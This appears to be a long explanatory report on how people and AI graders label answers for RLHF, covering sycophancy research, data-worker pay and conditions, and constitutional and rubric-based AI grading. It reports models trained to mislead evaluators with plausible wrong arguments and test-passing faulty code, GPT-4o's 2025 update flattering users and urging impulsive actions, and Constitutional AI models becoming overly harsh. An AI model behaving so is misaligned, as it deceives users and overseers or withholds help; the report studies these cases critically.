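Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. No person graded programs during training. The researchers had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they used two such tests instead.

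There is now serious doubt about how much of this was due to RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim, though they acknowledge in the forum version that their evidence isn't comprehensive. The timed evaluators did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, so the study still shows that answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this.

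### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The forum critique also distinguishes feedback from annotators, which standard RLHF relies on, from feedback from users. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, involved user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

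Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed.

Before release, the model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because it gave more weight to the users' response, which was easier to count. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the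 metrics look good.

### Are human preferences to blame?

Graders' liking for flattery may be only part of the reason models flatter people. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how a small preference for agreement can pass into a reward model and grow during training, even if the data contain both sides of every issue. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do.

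In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a bias in three human datasets, using an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote on answers to their own prompts) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from five countries. Some of this preference for agreement was harmless, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. That fits the conjecture about people labelling their own prompts, though the datasets differ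 in many other ways.

In some models, most of the sycophancy seems to come from training that happens before the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, with three to eight billion parameters, after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 points in those four. On a test of flattery in personal advice, scores had already risen from 41–53% after pretraining to about 75–84% after training on demonstrations. These models learned directly from fixed pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, so the results are weaker evidence about the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI described. They still suggest that cleaning up preference labels won't be enough if the demonstrations are sycophantic too.

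### Where people are the standard

None of this is a good reason to stop asking people. A factual question has an answer that doesn't depend on the graders, so a developer can check their labels against evidence and replace them with something more accurate. But the necklace question is about what people prefer, and someone who wants 53 words of advice isn't making a mistake that a better grader would correct. An AI grader might predict that preference well, but a developer can only find out by comparing its predictions with people's answers.

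Human labels still depend on who gives them and what they are asked. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, not whether the advice turned out well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing graders from a wider population and checking how often the data reward agreeing with a user who is wrong. To preserve real disagreement among graders, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every grader's label and had them predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better than standard reward models at telling contested pairs of answers from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who knows that a pair is contested can train the model to ask how much detail the user wants.

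## Who does the grading work, and how do their conditions affect the data?

AI developers employ few of their graders directly. They buy the work from vendors, which recruit and pay the graders. OpenAI, for example, hired the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. The developer usually decides what to grade and by what standard, while the vendor sets the pay and hours. Many graders also label images or test finished products, so researchers often call them data workers.

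### From developer to grader

Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many vendors there are. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, Silva cites the business database Crunchbase, which lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. She used public sources to identify at least 30 that supply human work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name the annotation services they used, and it doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

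Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Sama, which employ people and assign them to a client's project. Others are platforms, such as Mercor and Scale AI's Outlier, which sign up independent contractors and offer them tasks when a client has work. There may be more companies between the client and the worker. On one OpenAI project, Mercor found its contractors through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. A worker with a complaint may therefore have to pursue a firm that has no office in the worker's country.

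Vendors often depend on a few large clients. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while a large developer can easily send its work elsewhere. In 2023, US graders who worked on Google's models through the vendor Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year, Google announced that it would end its contract with Appen, which then accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise. Still, a vendor that could lose almost a third of its revenue at once is poorly placed to ask a client for more money or more time per task.

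### Sama and the low-paid market

Much of the low-paid work goes to outsourcing firms like Sama, a San Francisco-based company that until recently had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (TIME, January 2023) describes work that Sama did for OpenAI from late 2021. Workers read passages about violence, sexual abuse and other disturbing subjects and labelled them by type, and OpenAI used the labels to train a program that detects such text. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered team leaders, quality checks and other costs.

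The workers and Sama also disagreed about the pace. Workers told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the number at 70. The longest passages had more than 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. A worker labeling 250 passages would have had just over two minutes for each, and one labeling 70 would have had nearly eight. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

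Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama had raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025, which was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage. It offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Workers could be "benched" between contracts, waiting without pay for a new one. Sama didn't approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, found through unions, other contacts and a public call. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked sufficient evidence of good practice. Sama made or promised 22 changes during the assessment, such as paying workers for time spent in meetings.

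In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers about footage they labelled for Meta, which users of its smart glasses had recorded. It showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. One worker, whom Arends calls Grace, said Meta emptied their work queues the night the story came out. On 16 April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people because Meta was ending a "major engagement" in Nairobi (Associated Press, 2026). The workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*.

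Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, without saying which ones. Sama said it was surprised and had received no warning of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers for speaking out, and Meta did not respond. Grace had worked for Sama for over ten years and earned about 30,000 shillings ($230) a month before tax.

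Pay is low in the United States as well as in Africa. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. In addition, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

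### Contracts for professionals

Mercor and similar platforms offer professionals much better pay, but often for work that is just as insecure. In Project Lily, one of the better-documented jobs, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology site 404 Media, is based on leaked documents, real prompts and a person who works on the project. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then critique several possible replies and rate each from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. InstructGPT's contractors used the same scale.

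Reviewers are told to discourage flattery, excessive emojis and claims to human experience, such as a reply that begins "as a chef". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise check accuracy. A score of 7 therefore doesn't mean the reply is true. Reviewers earn over $50 an hour for work that one of them called "very rote".

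Project Lily can improve training data because its prompts come from real users, but most of those users probably don't expect a stranger to read them. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, though it admits the filter can miss some. The setting that makes conversations available for review is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts. Anthropic also confirmed to 404 Media that people review conversations to improve its models, but said they review only those of users who have switched on the relevant setting.

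Some contractors get almost no notice of when work will start or stop. A writer who goes by the pseudonym Katya in 凤凰网's feature had to agree to monitoring software on her computer before her first Mercor project. The project stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations, which she accepted because she had just lost one job without warning. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she kept working until she had to sleep.

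Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a similar case, that of a communications expert called Victoria who worked on a leading AI developer's project through an unnamed platform. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the project withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled the number of workers, who then competed for the available tasks. Victoria's paid hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks.

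On Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, workers have 20 minutes to finish a task at $20 an hour, and their pay is half that if they take longer, according to Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte*. This account comes from coverage of a legal complaint against Scale AI, and terms may differ between projects. Reported pay for human graders and other data workers thus covers an enormous range:

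| Workers | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Sama, Nairobi | At least $238 a month, or about $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week |
| US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Median of $15 an hour |
| Outlier freelancers in the legal complaint | $20 an hour, or half that beyond the time limit |
| Project Lily reviewers | Over $50 an hour |
| Mercor contractors | $111 an hour on average |

A lawyer paid the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised earns more in one hour than Sama's lowest-paid worker in Nairobi earns in a month, though the jobs differ in difficulty and living costs vary between countries.

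### How deadlines change a label

These accounts don't measure how pay or deadlines affect label accuracy, but the payment rules make some effects easy to predict. For example, an Outlier freelancer might have to choose between two answers, one of which contains a plausible false sentence that takes half an hour to check. The freelancer would earn $6.67 for stopping at 20 minutes and picking the answer that sounds better, but only $5 for taking 30 minutes and finding the mistake, if the lower rate applies to the whole task.

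Bonuses can add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years, said it had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. A person working for 16 hours without a break would have less than five minutes for each task. Some tasks may be that short, but the bonus rewards the number of tasks completed, not the care taken over them.

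In the US survey, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for their tasks thought it was often too short to do them accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union helped run the survey, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer. Their complaints are still plausible, and the time pressure matters because hurried graders will tend to rely on the same quick signs of quality, such as length or a confident tone, so their mistakes won't cancel out.

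Daily targets can have a similar effect. Sama now sets them automatically from its teams' average performance, which should keep them achievable within normal hours. But if everyone works faster for fear of missing the target, the average rises, and the next target may be higher.

### What graders can't ask or report

Insecure contracts discourage graders from reporting faulty questions. Sama workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched kept them from speaking up about problems. On Victoria's project, team leaders rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing rules, and some had posted notices telling people not to message them. A grader who gets no reply has to guess or skip the task, and may lose pay for skipping it.

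The rules can also be a problem. The Project Lily reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted one another. If a rule about friendly language changes on Wednesday, the same reply may deserve a 6 on Tuesday and a 4 on Thursday. Unless the developer records which version of the rules each reviewer followed, the two scores will look like a disagreement about quality.

Graders often don't know what their work is for. Katya's managers called the developer only "the client" and didn't tell her the project's purpose. Good instructions can partly make up for this but can't cover every case. A reply that suits a teenager practising English may be useless to a lawyer, and a grader who knows the intended user can allow for that without a special rule. Confidentiality agreements also prevent many workers from explaining publicly how they produced the data. AFP (2025) found that one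 former data worker could not even name her employer.

Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a grading project can reveal what they plan to improve next. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy. A month later, Scale laid off 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. But a developer can keep its name secret and still tell graders who the intended users are and what a good answer should do for them.

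When a project moves to another vendor, the new graders also have to learn its standards. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of graders outside their training data almost as well as those of graders in it, but all of these graders had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. After a hurried transfer between vendors, the new graders may not have passed the same test or be following the same instructions.

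### When graders use AI

A grader under time pressure can paste the task into a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for doing this. One contractor said that people in a workforce of thousands did it "all the time" and that vendors had caught "tons" of them. Another admitted to it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. These accounts come from a few contractors and are supported by internal documents, but they don't establish how common the practice is.

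Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI use. One document bars these reviewers from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI tools, including Grammarly and machine translation. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation and work completed suspiciously quickly. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The rule is understandable, but it makes it hard for an innocent contractor to answer the accusation. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

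The best-known measurement comes from an older paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They combined records of typing and pasting with a classifier trained on human and AI summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their classifier had an advantage over general AI detectors because it was trained on examples of the exact task.

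Veselovsky and other colleagues followed this up the same year in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but unusually alike, and summaries from people who had been asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information. Both studies looked at short pieces of writing, so the rates may be quite different for workers who only choose between two answers.

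When a grader copies a chatbot's choice, the developer records the label as human and may use it to check whether an AI grader agrees with people. If three of five graders follow the same chatbot, its choice always wins the majority vote, and the graders' agreement rises, so the labels look more reliable. A less serious problem is that the developer overpays. The chatbot might well be more accurate than a tired person with four minutes to spare, but the developer can buy its judgment directly for much less than $50 an hour.

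A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they felt guilty about the work and sabotaged it by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others rated the same prompts. The effect depends on how many labels the developer collects for each item. If four of five independent graders are each right 80% of the time and the fifth answers at random, their majority is right 90% of the time, down from 94% with five good graders. If the fifth always picks the worse answer, the figure falls to 82%. With only one grader per item, there are no other labels to outvote a saboteur's choice.

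Vendors can catch some saboteurs by mixing in items with known answers, but that works poorly where the right answer is a matter of taste. Several vendors have chosen closer surveillance, which could make cheating riskier but might also give graders who already resent the job another reason to do it badly.

### Who is responsible for the graders?

Vendors that use platforms generally describe their graders as independent. Scale AI told Silva that people on Remotasks, another of its platforms, choose when and how much to work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Le Bonniec disputes that people have this choice, at least on Outlier, because they can only work when there are tasks. Kenyan data labellers say that Remotasks suddenly shut them out in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Remotasks' parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for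 breaking the rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

The developers mostly refer to the vendors' obligations. OpenAI told TIME in 2023 that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Meta has said that its contractors must pay more than the local industry standard, and Amazon told Silva that its supply chain standards require safe conditions. Yet Amazon also recommends data vendors to its cloud customers. Silva found that it screens these vendors for security and confidentiality agreements, but found no indication that it checks their labour conditions. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that someone working directly for Meta would have better pay and protection.

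In the United States, the main legal dispute is whether graders are employees, who have a right to a minimum wage and overtime, or contractors, who generally don't. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* reports that Scale AI has settled lawsuits in California alleging that it misclassified and underpaid workers, and that the Labor Department dropped an investigation of the company. Bianet reports a $12.5 million settlement in April 2026. Settlements compensate some workers but don't determine whether graders on later projects are legally employees or contractors. Bianet also reports that Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, faces similar claims, and that Mercor faces several class actions over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers.

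European Union law may soon make that classification easier to challenge. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, workers are presumed to be employees when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A time limit that reduces pay seems to be relevant evidence of control, though the exact test depends on national law. The directive also restricts automated monitoring and requires human review of some automated decisions. It covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, was still developing a binding worldwide standard for platform work when Silva's report appeared.

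On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier workers and that some of them record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The complaints are about data protection, but noyb also disputes that the workers are independent. Scale called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate and said contributors consent to its practices, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*.

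Kenya is moving in the other direction. In August 2026, its parliament approved changes to a business bill that would make the outsourcing firm answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) says this would free Meta and other foreign clients from legal liability. Kenya's Court of Appeal had ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face claims from content moderators who had worked for its outsourcing firms. A case by 184 former moderators was before a Nairobi court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). The moderators screened Facebook posts and didn't grade AI answers, but the change would affect outsourced graders too. A grader in Nairobi could then hold the outsourcing firm responsible for an impossible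 deadline, but not the client that set it.

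## How does an AI grader work?

To use an AI grader, a developer sends a language model a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and one or more answers. An ordinary program then turns the model's output into a label or a reward.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic made the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of which answers were harmful. They replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution.

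Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers took a model they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model named an app that would do it. Software then prompted the model to identify ways its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote a short critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. The software then prompted it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hack. The software repeated this cycle four times for each request, drawing a principle at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, so that it would give such answers straight away. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

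The critiques were often wrong or overstated. In a conversation about stealing from a grocery store, one critique objected that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, although no children were involved. The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, the revisions scored almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique.

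In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model graded them. The grader's prompt contained the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:". A pretrained model continues text, so the grader would predict a letter next, and its probabilities for the two letters were scaled to sum to 100% and used as the label. If it gave (A) a probability of 0.06 and (B) 0.02, the label would be 75% for (A) and 25% for (B). These labels worked much better than labels rounded to a single choice.

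The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, but people still made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful requests, as well as the worked examples of critiques and comparisons given to the models.

Bai and colleagues also had the grader write out its reasoning step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended clearly in favor of one answer, so the grader's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering a label from 98% to 60% reduces the target gap between the two scores from 3.9 to 0.4.

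Crowd workers then talked to the finished models, compared their answers, and found the models trained on AI labels significantly less harmful than the one trained on human labels for harmlessness. Better instructions may explain part of this difference. The people who had labelled the older training data simply chose the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that", whereas the crowd workers in the final comparison were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection. Too much training on AI labels also made the models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to harmful requests.

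### AI labels against human labels

A fairer test needs human and AI labels for the same answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran one at Google, described in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human choices between pairs of answers and another on a large PaLM 2 model's choices between the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train copies of a small PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

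| Human judgment | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answer rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, neither of which is statistically different from an even split. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which probably helped them. Correcting for length lowered their win rates against the starting model to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

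The reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks. For helpful answers, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8%. Yet the final models trained with the two kinds of reward model were about equally good. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful it will be in training.

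The order in which the grader saw the two answers also affected its choice. The large PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first, and the smallest model did so for 56%, usually the second. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If the grader gives a summary 70% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%.

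In a simpler variant, the AI grader scores every answer during training and there is no reward model. The grader reads one answer and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the program takes the weighted average. For example, if the grader gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the answer's score is 7.1. This avoids the problem of old labels, because the scoring doesn't depend on a sample of the policy's early answers. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way 60% of the time over summaries from a model trained with a reward model, where the reward model's labels came from a grader of the same size. However, the developer has to run the grader on every answer during reinforcement learning, while a grader that only labels pairs for a reward model is no longer needed once reinforcement learning begins.

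### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent graders are generative reward models, which reason in writing before they give a score. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) includes a simple example, a prompt that instructs gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to act as an expert evaluator and give a single overall score from 0 to 10 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. A clear answer with a factual mistake and an accurate but confusing one might therefore both get a 6.

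In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking the grader to explain its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with human choices from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, and by just over one point on each of the other two tasks. With detailed instructions, the gain was 0.6 points on summaries and almost zero on the other tasks. The grader, PaLM 2, wasn't a reasoning model, so newer graders may gain more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, claims that graders that write out their reasoning also cope better with unfamiliar data than those that only output a number.

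At first, developers prompted a general model to explain its verdicts. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they later fine-tuned graders on examples, and have more recently used reinforcement learning that rewards a grader for reaching the right verdict. This training requires a supply of right verdicts, which several groups now get without asking people. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a Meta study of graders for questions about images, Lin, Hu and colleagues had a model describe an image and then put mistakes into another description, for instance by turning downtown skyscrapers into suburban colonial houses. They counted the unaltered description as the better one. For questions with short answers, they treated the model's most frequent answer as correct.

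The grader then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers fine-tuned it only on reasoning that had led to the expected choice both times. Over four rounds, a grader with 11 billion parameters improved from 38% to just over 50% on one benchmark. On the safety questions of a second benchmark, its score stayed near 32%, perhaps because swapping details in a description teaches a grader little about safety.

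This kind of training mostly checks the verdict and ignores the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models grade each answer against a list of criteria and takes the median credit for each criterion as correct. It rewards its own grader for matching that credit in the required format, and explicitly leaves the free-form reasoning unsupervised. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) describes an extra stage in which the grader rereads its reasoning, with the score removed, and scores again. The grader gets the highest reward for correcting a wrong score and a heavy penalty for abandoning a right one. This encourages it to reconsider, but the reward still depends on the scores.

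The written reasoning is therefore useful, but it doesn't reliably explain why the grader chose as it did. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 faulted a summary for saying that a man's girlfriend had graduated from college, when the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". A person who reads this can spot the mistake, which a score alone would have hidden. But a reader can't tell whether a verdict is right just from how sound the reasoning looks.

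### From a rubric to a reward

Grading is fairly easy when a question has a known answer. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o receives a factual question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and the reward is 1 if GPT-4o judges the response correct and 0 otherwise. A language model can recognise a right answer in unexpected wording that a simple text match would miss, but a weak model may also accept a long wrong answer.

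Most requests have no single reference answer, and for these developers increasingly use rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues give the standard calculation. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader decides whether the criterion holds for the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0), and a program computes the reward:

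R = [ sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria ] / sum of all |w|

A rubric for the bear story might give 5 points if the bear goes to the beach, 3 if it makes friends with a seal and 2 if it returns home. Story B, in which the bear stays on the beach, meets the first two criteria and gets 8/10, or 0.8. Story A meets all three and gets 1.

Suppose the developer also dislikes stories with a moral tacked on and adds that as a criterion with a weight of −2. The absolute values of the weights now sum to 12. Story B gets 10/12, or 0.83, if it has no moral, and 8/12, or 0.67, if it has one. A blank page gets 2/12, or 0.17, because it has no moral. That does little harm here, but a rubric made up mostly of things to avoid would give a blank page a high score.

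As in the medical run, a reward matters only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If 16 stories averaged 0.6, training would make a story that scored 0.8 more likely, but if they averaged 0.9, it would make the same story less likely.

Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole rubric into one prompt. The grader returns an explanation and a verdict of "true" or "false" for every criterion, and it should answer "true" only if the response meets every part of the criterion. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes graders that check one criterion at a time. The reward for each criterion is its weight if the verdict is "true" and zero otherwise. Separate checks keep one verdict from influencing the next, but a rubric with 26 criteria needs 26 calls to the grader for each response.

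Rubrics seem to work better than asking for an overall rating. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training with rubric-based rewards beat training with rating scales by up to 31% on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which tests hard science questions. HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics written by physicians, so the larger gain may partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. Developers can also use rubrics where a program already checks the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, mentions rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a maths solution even when the final answer is right.

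### What people still write and label

People usually decide what the grader should look for, though not always with much care. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them. The wording of the principles affects how the trained model behaves. When their models became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactive or accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve.

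Rubrics take more work because each prompt may need its own. Professionals write some and AI models generate others. A compromise is to train a model to write rubrics using people's choices between reports, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). The people don't write any criteria themselves.

People can also supply a small set of labels for calibration, which means adjusting a grader to match a chosen standard. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may be necessary. In the study, 21 AI graders compared about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. The graders often agreed about the qualities but not about which answer was better. For example, 19 graders split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found the second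 plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. They apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

If a rubric has numerical weights, the program uses them to combine the grader's verdicts on each criterion. If the prompt only lists criteria and asks for an overall choice, the grader determines how much each criterion counts, and different graders weigh them differently. Cao and colleagues kept the graders' verdicts on each criterion unchanged and used reference labels, some of them human, to find better weights. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning for all four graders they tried, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four when they used all the data.

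Reweighting can't correct a grader's mistake about the facts. When two graders chose different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. The full method also takes 174 calls to the grader for each pair, though a version with six qualities takes only 12 and did about as well as, or better than, putting the same six into a prompt.

A calibration set can also reveal where a grader fails to return valid output. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had people annotate 200 prompts to check a grader that assigned safety labels. The grader, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, returned valid output for 192 of them. All eight failures occurred on harmful prompts about self-harm, which are among the cases where a missing or wrong label matters most.

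The method limits the AI grader to recording the topic of a request and answering nine yes/no questions, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response refuses. Eight hand-written rules then determine the label. If the topic is sensitive, the user wants a specific method and the response refuses, the label is "justified refusal". If the response provides the information instead, the label is "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking places the refusal above it. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored answers without running the model again. If the grader misread the request, the label will be wrong even though it follows from the recorded answers, but an inspector can find the answer that caused the error.

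When no rule applies or the two verdicts tie, the pair gets no label. Lyu and Rahmani leave such pairs out, but a developer could send them to a person. Human review won't always settle the disagreement. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 21 pairs on which AI graders had disagreed. Their verdicts on separate qualities matched 93% of the time, but their overall choices matched only 58% of the time, so someone still has to decide which quality matters most.

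### What developers disclose

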